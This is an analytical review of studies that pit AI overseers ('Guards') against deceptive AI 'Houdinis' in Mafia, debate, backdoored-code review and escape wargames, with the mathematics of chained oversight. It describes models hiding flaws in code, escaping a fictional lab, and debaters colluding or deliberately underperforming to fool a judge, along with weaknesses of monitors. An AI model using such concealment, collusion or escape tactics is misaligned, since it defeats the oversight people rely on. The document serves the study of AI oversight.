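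The agents in this experiment work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A supervisor follows a recorded run and sees every irreversible action before it takes effect. The supervisor may replace one action during the run, without knowing whether the run will fail.

To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restore the shop to its exact state at that moment, carry out the supervisor's action and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's own action and subtract its success rate, so that the supervisor gets no credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. They also deduct five points for each intervention, to discourage needless interruptions. The five supervisors all saw the same 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

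| Supervisor | Net score | Improvement on failing runs, in percentage points | Interventions on succeeding runs | Tokens written per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 1,008 |

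DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was statistically tied with the leader and significantly better than GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI. The rest of the order is less certain, because the net scores have margins of error of about nine points and only three of the ten differences between supervisors are significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

GPT-6.1 Sol was better at understanding failures than at preventing them. In a separate test, models saw a complete failed run, knew that it had failed, and could replace any one action. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45.2 points in this test, compared with 30.6 when supervising the same runs live. When supervising live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document or order, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. If a model's abilities to understand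 and prevent failures can differ this much, a single number for general capability can't predict both well.

Of the 13 models in the test on completed runs, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came twelfth, but none of the differences between models was significant after correction. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. When Canale and Soulis raised that setting for Claude Haiku 5.5, its score rose 15.2 points, enough to move it from last place to fourth.

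Reasoning effort may also explain part of the live result. The two leading supervisors wrote several times as much per decision as the others, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the least. The small model may have done well because it thought for longer, in which case the experiment measured effort more than any special talent for oversight.

The agents made honest mistakes rather than trying to deceive anyone, and all of them were small models, so the experiment does not test whether a weak Guard can stop a strong Houdini. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, so it was often supervising itself. That might have helped it recognise familiar errors or made it miss the kinds of errors it makes itself. The tasks came from one simulated business, and two of its three types of work produced almost all the failures.

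These results are compatible with an upward-sloping curve for Guards. With a slope of 0.5, a 100-point lead in general Elo adds only 50 points in the game, which raises a Guard's chance of winning from 50 to 57 percent, all else equal. Differences in training or reasoning effort could easily reverse that advantage. The curve may describe the average of many models well but still be a poor way to choose an overseer, so developers would need to test each candidate on the oversight task itself.

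A model's position on the horizontal axis can also depend on its effort setting. The Arena changelog lists Claude Opus 5 separately at "High" and "Max", so the same model can have more than one general Elo. To place it on a curve, researchers would need to run it in the oversight game at the same setting used for its rating.

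## What the four oversight games measured

Engels and colleagues played most of their games between 20 February and 20 April 2025. They plot the fitted curves but do not give the slopes, intercepts or R² (the share of the variation in ratings that a curve explains), so the table shows the direction of each result, not its size. Its last column comes from the colour scales of their win-rate charts and is approximate.

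| Game | Guard | Houdini | Models | Amount of play | As general Elo rises, Guard ratings | As general Elo rises, Houdini ratings | Guard win rates across pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One hidden killer | 14 | Number of games not stated | Rise faster | Rise | 20–100% |
| Debate | Judge | Both debaters | 13 | 20 questions from each of four data sets | Rise, except on BoolQ | Stay flat | 40–90% |
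| Backdoor Code | Code reviewer | Author of a flawed program | 14 | 225 programming problems | Rise slightly | Rise faster | 50–90% |
| Wargames | Monitor | AI trying to escape | 13 | 50 games per pairing | Rise | Stay mostly flat | 20–80% |

Debate has 13 models because the service that supplied them dropped Gemini Pro, an older Google model, before those games took place. Two charts of Backdoor Code results include an extra model, Qwen-Plus, which is not in the published list or the win-rate charts. It may be the missing fifteenth model in the post about the study. Companies may also have updated some models during the two months without changing their names. Engels and colleagues mention ChatGPT-4o as a possible case but doubt that any updates affected the results much.

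### Mafia

Each night the hidden Mafia player eliminates one of the five villagers, and each day the survivors talk and then vote one player out. The game ends when they vote out the Mafia player or only one villager is left. A day's discussion has three rounds, and every survivor speaks once per round in random order. The first round of the game is for introductions, and the last round of each day is for settling on a suspect.

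In a sample game, Gemini 2.0 Flash played all six roles. Another player accused Emma, a villager, of being quiet, and Emma admitted that a guilty player would behave the same way. She asked Mary, who was the Mafia, what Mary would do differently in that position. Mary replied that any answer might make her look more suspicious. A third player told the group to drop the hypotheticals and look at what people had actually done.

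Ratings rose roughly linearly with general Elo in both roles, and more steeply for the villagers. Engels and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability help detection more than deception.

The Guards' advantage in slope may also come from the make-up of the teams. One model plays all five villagers, so a better Guard model upgrades five of the six players, while a better Houdini model upgrades only one. Villagers also take part in the discussion they are judging, so a more capable model improves both their questions and their judgments. Researchers could test this explanation by upgrading one villager at a time. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from upgrading more players, not from detection being easier to improve than deception.

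Voting also makes both slopes steeper than they would be in a two-player game. Suppose four villagers are alive and three of them must agree to remove the Mafia. If each independently picks the right suspect 50 percent of the time, the vote succeeds 31 percent of the time. If each is right 60 percent of the time, it succeeds 48 percent of the time. That is a gain of 70 Elo points for each villager but 120 for the group. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller. A better liar who lowers each villager's accuracy also lowers the group's by more. Voting therefore can't explain why Guards gain faster, but it does mean the slopes depend on the number of players. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a different mix of players, such as several Mafia players or villagers of mixed ability, might scale differently.

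Writing style is a possible confounder that they do not discuss. In 182 of the 196 pairings, the killer runs on a different model from all the other players. Villagers might identify the killer by its longer answers or different stock phrases, without detecting any deception. This would help Guards most when the two models differ most, which could make oversight look easier at wide capability gaps. The existing games can be used to check this. In the other 14 pairings, all players run on the same model, so if style gives the killer away, Guards should do worse in those games than their ratings predict.

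In the lowest-scoring pairings, villagers won only about 20 percent of games. Random voting would win about 47 percent if the first killing comes before the first vote. It evidently does, because the instructions for choosing a victim cover the case where nobody has spoken yet. Discussion may have misled those villagers so badly that they would have done better to ignore it. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of games per pairing, which the study does not state for Mafia. Chance alone would rarely produce a result that low in 50 games, but it easily could in ten.

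### Debate

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, defend opposing answers to a question over three rounds. Alice always goes first, and each debater sees everything said so far. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. The Guard wins if the judge picks the correct one. Each of the four data sets supplied 20 questions:

- TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.
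- QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages.
- PrOntoQA has logic problems that take several steps of reasoning.

For QuALITY and BoolQ, the debaters can read the source text and the judge can't, which imitates a situation where an AI knows things its overseer doesn't. TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA have no source text to hide from the judge.

Judges with higher general Elo did better on TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, though the PrOntoQA results were noisier. The debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues call this promising because it suggests that a specialised overseer could remain effective against extremely persuasive opponents.

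The flat line may follow from the way the game assigns its players. Each pairing has one Guard model and one Houdini model, so the same model argues for both the correct and the incorrect answer. Suppose a debater's persuasiveness is worth s Elo points, and arguing for the truth adds a bonus of b points with a given judge. The honest debater then has s + b points and the dishonest one has s, and the judge picks the correct answer with probability

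p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−b/400))

The debaters' persuasiveness cancels out. If the truth gives a 200-point advantage, the judge is right 76 percent of the time, whether both debaters are mediocre or both are brilliant. A Houdini's rating can change only if greater capability changes b.

It could change b in either direction. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which corresponds to a rising b. In the MIT game, this would mean that stronger Houdinis lose more often, which would lower their ratings. The Double ReLU as defined can level off but can't fall, so a mild decline might also appear as a flat line.

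The experiment is still fair to debate, because proponents of debate want to match a persuasive model against an equally persuasive opponent and would hope to see a flat line. But a Houdini spends half its effort in Debate defending the correct answer, whereas in the other three games it always works against the Guard. Its Debate rating is therefore weak evidence of how well a persuasive liar would do alone or against a weaker honest opponent. Researchers could measure that by fixing the honest debater and varying only the dishonest one.

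The cancellation also requires both debaters to try their best. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. If the honest debater deliberately argued 400 points below its ability, a 200-point advantage for the truth would become a 200-point disadvantage, and the judge's accuracy would fall from 76 to 24 percent. They also note that models may be better at arguing for some positions than others, whether true or not. They leave both problems out of their study.

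A reader of Engels and colleagues' post asked whether debate is then limited by the alignment and resistance to deception of "this model", apparently meaning the judge. No reply appears on the post, but the results suggest the answer is at least partly yes. If the debaters' capability makes no difference, most of the variation in accuracy must come from the judge and the question.

More capable judges may also have done better because they already knew the answers. This is a particular concern for TruthfulQA, the data set behind the main Debate result, because it has no source text to hide from the judge and its questions have been public since 2021. Comparing judges with and without a debate would separate knowledge from skill at judging. Kenton and colleagues made that comparison in their earlier study and found that debate helped when the judge could not see the source text, but results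 were mixed when there was no text to hide. On that evidence, QuALITY is a better test of oversight than TruthfulQA.

BoolQ is the exception, with mostly flat ratings for judges as well as debaters. The questions may have been so easy that even weak judges got them right, or the debates may have contained nothing extra that strong judges could use. Accuracy would be near 100 percent in the first case and near 50 percent in the second, so the win rates for BoolQ alone could distinguish them. Hiding the passage can't be the whole explanation, because judges improved on QuALITY under the same conditions. An appendix to the paper describes the trends on all four data sets as similar, which overlooks this exception.

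Twenty questions is also a small sample. A judge with a true accuracy of 75 percent would typically score about ten percentage points too high or too low. Facing 13 different debaters doesn't reduce this error much if the questions stay the same, because a question that is easy to judge in one debate will probably be easy in the others. All judges saw the same questions, so the slope, which reflects differences between judges, is more reliable than the intercept, which reflects their overall lead over the debaters.

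The study measures how judges vary within one debate format, so it leaves open how far debate can go as a method of oversight. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that question.

### Backdoor Code

Engels and colleagues adapted this game from work by Greenblatt and colleagues on how to review code edits by untrusted models. The Houdini receives a competition-level programming problem with a correct solution and returns an altered program. To win, it must meet three conditions:

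1. The altered program passes the original tests, which the Houdini can't see.
2. It gives a wrong answer on an input that the Houdini names.
3. The Guard does not flag it.

The Houdini gets up to five attempts at each problem to meet the first two conditions, and loses if every attempt fails. The first program that meets both goes to the Guard with all comments removed. The Guard judges it five separate times, and the majority verdict counts.

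Guards and Houdinis both improved with general Elo, but Houdinis improved faster. Engels and colleagues warn in their post that a future model could therefore be better at attacking than at guarding. Guards were ahead among the models they tested. Even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

The steep Houdini slope looks less alarming when the win rate is split into two factors. A Houdini's chance of winning is the share of problems on which it produces a working entry, multiplied by the share of those entries that the Guard misses. Engels and colleagues found that more capable models produced working entries on a much larger share of problems, but these entries were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models.

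The first factor alone can produce a steep slope. Suppose a Guard misses 80 percent of working entries. A Houdini that produces working entries for 20 percent of problems wins 16 percent of its games, and one that does so for 50 percent wins 40 percent. The second Houdini rates 218 Elo points higher even though it is no better at concealment.

Once a Houdini produces working entries for every problem, only better concealment can raise its win rate. Against a Guard that catches 60 percent of working entries, a Houdini that never improved at concealment could win at most 40 percent of its games. A straight line fitted to the current models doesn't include this limit. Whether attackers overtake Guards therefore depends mainly on concealment, the skill that did not improve with capability in these games.

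Much of the Guards' apparent strength also comes from Houdinis failing to produce working entries. Judging by the scale of the published chart, the best Houdini produced working entries for about 120 of the 225 problems, a little over half, and the Guard won the rest by default. If the strongest Houdinis won about half their games against the weakest Guards, those Guards must have caught very few working entries.

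Failed entries also shrink the measured differences between Guards. If every entry worked, a Guard that catches 60 percent of working entries would rate 311 Elo points above one that catches 20 percent. The difference would fall to 170 points if half the entries worked, and to 128 if a tenth did. The nearly flat Guard slope may therefore understate how much capability helps with reviewing code. Rating Guards only on working entries would give a fairer comparison.

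The concealment finding also needs some caution because Engels and colleagues show it for only one Guard, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and a stronger or weaker one might give a different result. The Houdinis' working entries also come from different sets of problems. A weak model may succeed only on the easiest problems, while a strong model also succeeds on harder ones, where hiding a flaw could be easier or more difficult. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved would remove this effect.

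The rules give Houdinis little chance to improve at concealment. They stop at their first working entry, so they never choose the least noticeable of several, and they do not learn which earlier entries the Guard caught. A real attacker might be able to do both. Still, one program got past all but three of the Guards, so models could sometimes conceal a flaw well even under these rules.

This game does not penalise the Guard for false alarms. The scoring, as Engels and colleagues describe it, includes no unaltered programs, so a Guard that flagged everything would win every time. In a real company, a reviewer who did this would stop all work. A high Guard rating may therefore reflect a readiness to flag code as well as skill at finding problems, and a model that became better at recognising harmless code would not earn a higher rating. Mixing in unaltered programs and penalising false alarms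 would fix this. Mafia and Debate do not have this problem because the Guard has to choose between players or answers.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws are simpler than those in real attacks and often obvious to people. Real software also spans many files, which gives an attacker more places to hide a flaw and a reviewer more to read. The game uses only short, self-contained programs, so the slopes for larger projects could be quite different.

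### Wargames

The wargame is set at OpenMind, a fictional company close to building human-level AI. The Houdini plays the company's AI and is instructed to gain trust and try to escape. The Guard plays a monitor whose job is to prevent the escape. A third model, the Narrator, runs the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash plays this role in every match.

A game lasts five simulated months. Each month, each player sends the Narrator a list of five actions. The Narrator combines them into a story and sends each player an account from that player's point of view. After the fifth month, the Houdini wins if the Narrator decides that the AI has escaped.

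In their April 2025 post, Engels and colleagues wrote that Guards and Houdinis both improved with capability, Houdinis more slowly, and that the Guards' ratings fitted their curve much better than the Houdinis' did. In the October version of the paper, they instead describe the Houdini ratings as mostly constant. New games probably do not explain the change in description, because most of the experiments had finished by 20 April.

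A shallow slope with a lot of scatter would fit either description. If the 13 Houdini ratings were typically 50 points off the line, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.17, and a slope of 0.3 would not be significantly different from zero. Such a slope would still matter at wide gaps, because a 400-point rise in the Houdini's general Elo would add 120 points to its rating in the game and cut a Guard's chance of winning from 50 to 33 percent. The safest conclusion is that Houdinis gained less than Guards and may have gained nothing.

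Engels and colleagues tried to change this result by limiting players to five actions and telling the Narrator to be strict, hoping that stronger Houdinis would then do better. Neither change made much difference, and the published games include both. They deserve credit for looking for a version of the game less favourable to oversight, but they did not try a different Narrator, which may matter more than the instructions.

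Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the Narrator, both writes the story and decides the winner, so a clever plan helps a Houdini only if Gemini recognises it as clever. Gemini's general Elo of 1356 is higher than every other player's except ChatGPT-4o's, so it may judge most of them competently. But a much stronger Houdini could lose because its plan was too subtle for the Narrator to follow. The flat curve might then reflect the Narrator's limited ability to tell the strongest Houdinis apart.

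The transcripts contain signs of the Narrator's habits. The scientist whom the AI tries to manipulate is called Dr Anya Sharma in 12 percent of them, a name that Engels and colleagues traced to a character on a chatbot site. Engels and colleagues also sorted the Houdinis' behaviour into eight broad strategies and had the Narrator score how far each model used them. The models had similar profiles, which the researchers suggest may be why stronger ones did not win more. That is possible, but the similarity could also come from the Narrator, which wrote much of the material it scored and may tend to tell the same kind of story whatever the players do.

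The Narrator may also favour Google models, because language models that act as judges sometimes prefer text resembling their own. The Narrator is a Google model, as are six of the 13 players, one of which is the same model. These six range from weak to strong, so favouritism would probably add scatter more than tilt the curves, but it would still make individual ratings less reliable.

Engels and colleagues could test much of this without playing new games. They could give the saved transcripts to several other models, and some to people, and ask who won. If the verdicts agreed, the scoring would be sound, although the original Narrator would still have shaped the stories. Replaying some pairings with a different Narrator would test that influence.

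Engels and colleagues also stress that acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out. A model may write a persuasive plan that it could not execute, or fail at storytelling while being competent with real systems. As in Backdoor Code, only one kind of failure counts. The verdict depends on whether the AI escaped, not on whether it did any useful work, so a monitor would not be penalized for being far more restrictive than would be practical for a company.

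### Two rules for designing oversight games

Engels and colleagues use these results to draw two rules for designers of oversight games. The Guards' curve should have a higher intercept than the Houdinis', so that the task favours the overseer. The Guards' slope should also be steep and the Houdinis' shallow, so that oversight improves as models become more capable.

"Intercept" makes more sense here as the difference between the two roles at the same general Elo within the tested range, which can be called the Guard advantage at equal capability. It can't have its usual meaning of a line's height at a general Elo of zero, which is 1,103 points below the weakest model in the study. If Guards and Houdinis were level at a general Elo of 1240, with slopes of 1 and 0.5, extending both lines to zero would put the Guards 620 points behind, purely because their line is steeper. With the usual meaning,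 games would do worse on the first rule because they met the second.

If the Guard stays the same while the Houdini improves, the Guard loses m_H points of domain Elo for every extra point of capability gap. A steep Guard slope helps only if developers can replace the overseer with a better one. A human overseer's ability changes little from one generation of AI to the next, so in that case a shallow Houdini slope is more valuable than a steep Guard slope.

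Backdoor Code meets the first rule because its Guards lead at equal capability, partly because of all the entries that fail. Its Houdinis gain faster, so it doesn't meet the second.

Debate fits the second rule best, because judges improve while debaters' performance stays flat. BoolQ is an exception, and the flatness may come from one model arguing both sides. Debate also meets the first rule wherever judges are right more than half the time, but this is a low bar because they could be right about half the time by guessing.

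Wargames meets the second rule if the October description is right, but less fully if the April description is right. Mafia meets half of it, because Guards gain faster but Houdinis also improve. In both games, the Guards' win rates range from well below 50 percent to well above it, so the ranges alone do not show which role leads when the models are equally capable. Engels and colleagues explicitly report a higher Guard intercept only for Backdoor Code.

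Designers can raise a Guard's rating by changing the rules, such as by giving the Houdini fewer attempts. Such a change makes real supervision safer only if developers can impose the same restriction on the AI they supervise. The hidden tests in Backdoor Code are a realistic example, because a company can keep its tests away from the model that writes its code. A lenient referee, or no penalty for false alarms, would raise the Guard's rating just as much, but neither has an equivalent in real supervision.

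## From one wide capability gap to several narrower steps

The fitted curves and the Elo formula show how a single Guard's chance of winning falls as the Houdini's capability lead grows. A chain of overseers is worth building only if it does better than that single Guard.

### The success curve for one step

Suppose both players are on the straight part of their curves. If the Guard's general Elo is x and the Houdini is ahead by the capability gap, their domain ratings are

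E_G = a_G + m_G x

E_H = a_H + m_H (x + gap)

where a_G and a_H set the heights of the two lines. Under the Elo formula, 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the Guard's odds is its lead in domain Elo, so

400 log₁₀(odds) = (a_G − a_H) + (m_G − m_H) x − m_H × gap

The first two terms add up to the Guard advantage, the Guard's lead over a Houdini with the same general Elo. The last term is what the Houdini gains from being more capable. For example, if the Guard advantage is 200 points and m_H is 1, a gap of 200 points makes the contest even, and a gap of 400 leaves the Guard trailing by 200, with a 24 percent chance of winning.

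The gap alone determines the success rate only when the two slopes are equal, because x then drops out of the formula. Otherwise the same gap can be easy or hard to oversee, depending on how capable both players are. The table shows this for a gap of 200 points in four invented games. In each game, a Guard and a Houdini that both have a general Elo of 1200 would be evenly matched.

| Guard's general Elo | Equal slopes (m_G = 1, m_H = 1) | Guards gain faster (m_G = 1, m_H = 0.5) | Houdinis gain faster (m_G = 0.5, m_H = 1) | Flat Houdini curve (m_G = 0.5, m_H = 0) |
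|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 24% | 36% | 24% | 50% |
| 1400 | 24% | 50% | 15% | 64% |
| 1600 | 24% | 64% | 9% | 76% |

A success rate for a 400-point gap is incomplete without the general Elo of the Guard or the Houdini. If Houdinis improve faster than Guards, oversight would get worse with each generation at a company that always kept its overseer 200 points behind its newest model.

In the last column, m_H is zero, so the gap disappears from the formula and the Houdini's strength makes no difference. The Guard would do as well against a Houdini 2,000 points ahead as against one 200 points ahead, and only a better Guard would change the odds. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from a line that looks flat over a few hundred points, since even a slope of 0.1 would set the Guard back 200 points over a gap of 2,000.

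### Putting other models in between

To model nested scalable oversight (NSO), Engels and colleagues divide the capability gap between the starting Guard and the target Houdini into n equal steps. If the gap is 600 points and n is 3, the starting Guard oversees a model 200 points above itself. That model then oversees one 400 points above the starting Guard, which oversees the target.

In their post, Engels and colleagues compare the process to a ball bouncing between the Houdini curve and the Guard curve. Each intermediate model plays first as a Houdini and then as a Guard, so both ratings matter. Its general capability stays the same when it switches roles, so each switch adds the rating advantage that a Guard has over an equally capable Houdini. Each step then loses some of that advantage because the next Houdini is more capable than the Guard.

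The chain succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. If three steps each work 80 percent of the time, all three work 51 percent of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of AI agents on long tasks, calculates that even when each step is 99 percent reliable, a process is more likely than not to contain an error once it reaches 69 steps. Both calculations assume the steps are independent, and dependence between them could make the true probability much higher or lower than the product.

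Two gaps describe the chain's task. The general gap, D_general, is the target Houdini's general Elo minus the starting Guard's, and the domain gap, D_domain, is the same difference in domain Elo. If the starting Guard faced the target directly, its chance of winning would depend only on the domain gap.

At step j, the current Guard is j − 1 steps more capable than the starting Guard, and the current Houdini is still n − j steps below the target. Both facts reduce the Houdini's lead, which at that step is

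d_j = D_domain − [m_G (j − 1) + m_H (n − j)] × D_general / n

The probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the n individual chances:

p(n) = ∏ 1 / (1 + 10^(d_j/400)), for j = 1 to n

If both slopes are 1, the square bracket equals n − 1 at every step. All the steps are then equally hard, and the formula becomes

p(n) = (1 + 10^((D_domain − D_general + D_general/n)/400))^(−n)

With these slopes, D_general − D_domain is the Guard advantage at equal capability. The exponent therefore represents the Houdini's lead in each step, which is the width of the step minus the Guard advantage. A step favours the Guard only if it is narrower than the Guard advantage.

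Engels and colleagues find the best number of steps by evaluating the formula for every n from 1 to 20, and for larger n until the probability starts to fall. They repeat this for general gaps of up to 2,000 points and domain gaps from −2,000 to 2,000.

### Two worked examples

These calculations use slopes of 1 and invented gaps. Suppose first that the general gap is 500 points and the domain gap is 300. Guard then has a 200-point advantage at equal capability.

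| Steps | Width of each step | Guard's lead in each step | Chance per step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | −300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 250 | −50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 | 33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 125 | 75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Two steps give the best odds of success, though only slightly better than one. Splitting the gap in two raises the chance of success at each step from 15.1 to 42.9 percent, but both steps must succeed. A third step makes each handover easier still, but not by enough to offset the added chance of failure.

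The second example has a general gap of 1,000 points and a domain gap of zero. The target is far more capable than the starting Guard in general, but no better at this game. The Guard advantage at equal capability is then 1,000 points.

| Steps | Guard's lead in each step | Chance per step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 94.7% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 750 | 98.7% | 94.8% |
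| 6 | 833 | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 900 | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 990 | 99.7% | 71.6% |

In this case, a chain of smaller steps raises the odds of successful oversight from about even to fairly likely. Most of the benefit comes from adding the second step. Anything from four to ten steps gives nearly the same result, so a developer who could only roughly estimate the best number would lose little.

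Some finite number of steps is always best, because narrowing a step can't make it perfectly safe. Even if the Guard and the Houdini were equally capable, the Guard would still sometimes lose, about 0.3 percent of the time in the second example. Once the steps are narrow, adding more barely lowers the risk per step, but each added step is another chance to fail. With enough steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds approaches zero.

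### When a second step is worth adding

The two examples differ mainly in the Guard advantage, and it is possible to work out exactly how large it has to be for two steps to beat one. Let k be the Houdini's odds against an equally capable Guard, and let r be the factor by which half the gap multiplies those odds. With slopes of 1, k is 10^(−advantage/400) and r is 10^(D_general/800). One step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + kr²), and two steps with probability 1/(1 + kr)². Two steps are better when

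(1 + kr)² < 1 + kr²

which simplifies to k < 1 − 2/r. Since k can't be negative, r has to be above 2, and that requires a general gap of more than 241 points.

| General gap | Guard advantage at which two steps overtake one |
|---|---|
| 241 or less | None is large enough |
| 274 | 416 |
| 300 | 322 |
| 400 | 174 |
| 500 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 21 |

If the slopes were 1, splitting even the MIT study's widest gap, 274 points, would help only in a game where the Guard beat an equally capable Houdini more than about 92 percent of the time. Steeper slopes reduce the smallest gap at which splitting can help, because the effect depends on the slope multiplied by the gap. With slopes of 2, that smallest gap would be about 120 points of general Elo. Chains help most across gaps wider than the study could measure.

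### Three limiting cases

Engels and colleagues derive the best number of steps for three situations, again with slopes of 1.

**The Guard has an enormous advantage.** Here the domain gap is strongly negative. Engels and colleagues at one point describe these as very hard oversight games, but they are hard only for the Houdini. Each step almost always succeeds, so the chain's chance of failing is close to the sum of the chances at each step:

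failure ≈ n × 10^((D_domain − D_general)/400) × 10^(D_general/(400n))

Adding steps raises the first factor and lowers the last. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

1/n − D_general ln(10) / (400n²) = 0

and therefore

n* = D_general ln(10) / 400

The best step is 400/ln(10), or about 174 points, wide, which means the Houdini's extra capability multiplies its odds of winning by e, roughly 2.7. This width doesn't depend on the size of the Guard advantage, so making an already easy game easier doesn't change how many overseers the chain should have. For a general gap of 1,500 points, the best number of steps, n*, is 8.63. The number of steps has to be whole, and nine is slightly better than eight.

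When the domain gap is very large and positive, one step is best, because each extra step adds another contest that the Guard will probably lose, and narrowing the steps doesn't improve its odds enough to compensate. Suppose the general gap is 500 and the domain gap is 900, so a Guard trails by 400 points even against a Houdini of equal capability. In a single step, the Guard trails by 900 points and has a 0.56 percent chance of winning. With two steps, it trails by 650 points in each, and the chain succeeds only 0.05 percent of the time.

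If neither role has an advantage at equal capability, the general gap equals the domain gap. If y is the Houdini's odds in each of n steps, its odds in one direct contest are yⁿ. The chain succeeds with probability 1/(1 + y)ⁿ, and the single step with probability 1/(1 + yⁿ). Expanding (1 + y)ⁿ gives 1 + yⁿ plus other positive terms, so the chain is always less likely to succeed. For a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 9.1 percent of the time with one step and 5.8 percent with two.

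This third case marks the boundary of the region where a chain can help. The Guard advantage needed to make a second step worthwhile shrinks as the gap grows, falling to 21 points at a gap of 1,000.

Between these extremes, the best step is wider than 174 points. A smaller Guard advantage makes each handover riskier, so the chain should have fewer handovers. The next table gives the best width for a long chain with slopes of 1 and the chance of getting safely through each 400 points of general Elo at that width.

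| Guard advantage at equal capability | Best width of a step | Chance of getting through each 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 360 | 15% |
| 200 | About 260 | 26% |
| 400 | About 200 | 58% |
| 1,000 | About 174 | 98% |

Across the table, the best step width changes by a factor of two, while the chance of success changes by a factor of more than six. The Guard advantage matters far more than the choice of n, so a developer with limited time should work on improving the Guard's advantage in the game before adjusting the length of the chain.

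### Games that favour the Houdini, and flat curves

The slopes in a real game will rarely be equal. Engels and colleagues repeated their numerical search with other slopes and found much the same pattern, with one step always best once the domain gap exceeded the general gap times the average of the two slopes. They report this boundary as an observation, but it can be proved.

At the boundary, a Guard and a Houdini halfway across the gap would be evenly matched. If the Houdini is at least as strong as the Guard there, its average lead over the n steps is at least D_domain/n. For a given average lead, the chain does best when the leads are equal, because the logarithm of the Guard's chance falls faster as its deficit grows. So the chain does no better than n equal steps with a lead of D_domain/n each, and those are worse than a single step by the same expansion of (1 + y)ⁿ as before.

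One step is also best whenever m_H is zero, even if the Guard has a large advantage. All Houdinis are then equally hard to oversee, so the starting Guard is as likely to succeed against the target as against the first Houdini in the chain. Further steps only add chances to fail, however good the later Guards are.

A flat Guard curve leads to the same result. If m_G is zero, the last Guard is no better at the game than the first, so it has the same chance against the target. The earlier steps only add contests before that one. NSO can help only if weaker Houdinis are easier to oversee and stronger Guards are better at oversight.

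Engels and colleagues recommend choosing a game with a flat Houdini curve, among other properties, but in such a game no chain of overseers can have a better chance of success than the starting Guard. If people are the starting Guard and are right 75 percent of the time, inserting ten AI overseers can only lower that figure.

The same reasoning explains why the theory can leave out the plateaus of the Double ReLU. Engels and colleagues write in their post that, surprisingly, it is enough to consider the straight parts of the curves. If a more capable Houdini is no harder to beat, the Guard can oversee it directly, and if the next Guard would be no better, there is no reason to add it to the chain. This assumes that developers can choose where each step ends. If the steps all had to be equal, some might end on a plateau and be wasted.

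When the slopes differ and neither is zero, the steps are no longer equally risky. The first step is the riskiest if Guards gain faster, because they do better against Houdinis at each later step, and the last is the riskiest if Houdinis gain faster. Suppose again that the general gap is 500 and the domain gap is 300, but that m_G is 1.5 and m_H is 0.5. In a two-step chain, oversight has a 27 percent chance of succeeding in the first step and a 61 percent chance in the second. The chance that both succeed is 16.2 percent, below the 18.4 percent for equal slopes but above the 15.1 percent for one step.

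Swapping the two slopes while holding both gaps fixed would give the same 16.2 percent, with the steps in reverse order. It makes no difference which side gains faster, because the domain gap already includes the Houdini's gains over the whole distance. For a given starting Guard and a given advantage, a steeper Houdini curve makes oversight harder by producing a larger domain gap.

Equal steps are best when the slopes are equal but may not be when they differ, though the loss from using them can be small. In a game with m_G at 1, m_H at 0.5, a starting Guard advantage of 300 points and a general gap of 400, a two-step chain with the handover at the midpoint succeeds 64.5 percent of the time. Moving the handover to 230 points raises this to 64.7 percent, while a single step succeeds 64.0 percent of the time.

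### Why a wider gap can seem to make oversight easier

Engels and colleagues report from their search that, counterintuitively, a larger general gap makes oversight easier if the domain gap stays the same. Readers could easily miss how much that condition assumes.

In the first example, the general gap was 500, the domain gap was 300, and the best chain succeeded 18.4 percent of the time. There are two ways to double the general gap.

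| Case | General gap | Domain gap | Guard advantage | One step | Best chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 300 | 200 | 15.1% | 18.4% (2 steps) |
| Same domain gap | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 15.1% | 76.2% (6 steps) |
| Same game, stronger target | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 1.0% | 3.4% (4 steps) |

If the domain gap stays at 300, the chance of success rises to 76.2 percent. But the target can be 500 points more capable and no better at the game only if the game itself is different. Oversight gets easier because the Guard advantage has grown from 200 points to 700. The wider gap only allows the chain to use that advantage several times.

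A developer facing a more capable model usually has the same game and the same starting Guard, so the domain gap grows by m_H for every point of general gap. If the curves are unchanged, the best chance of successful oversight falls from 18.4 percent to 3.4 percent. The second figure is the square of the first because the longer chain consists of two copies of the shorter one.

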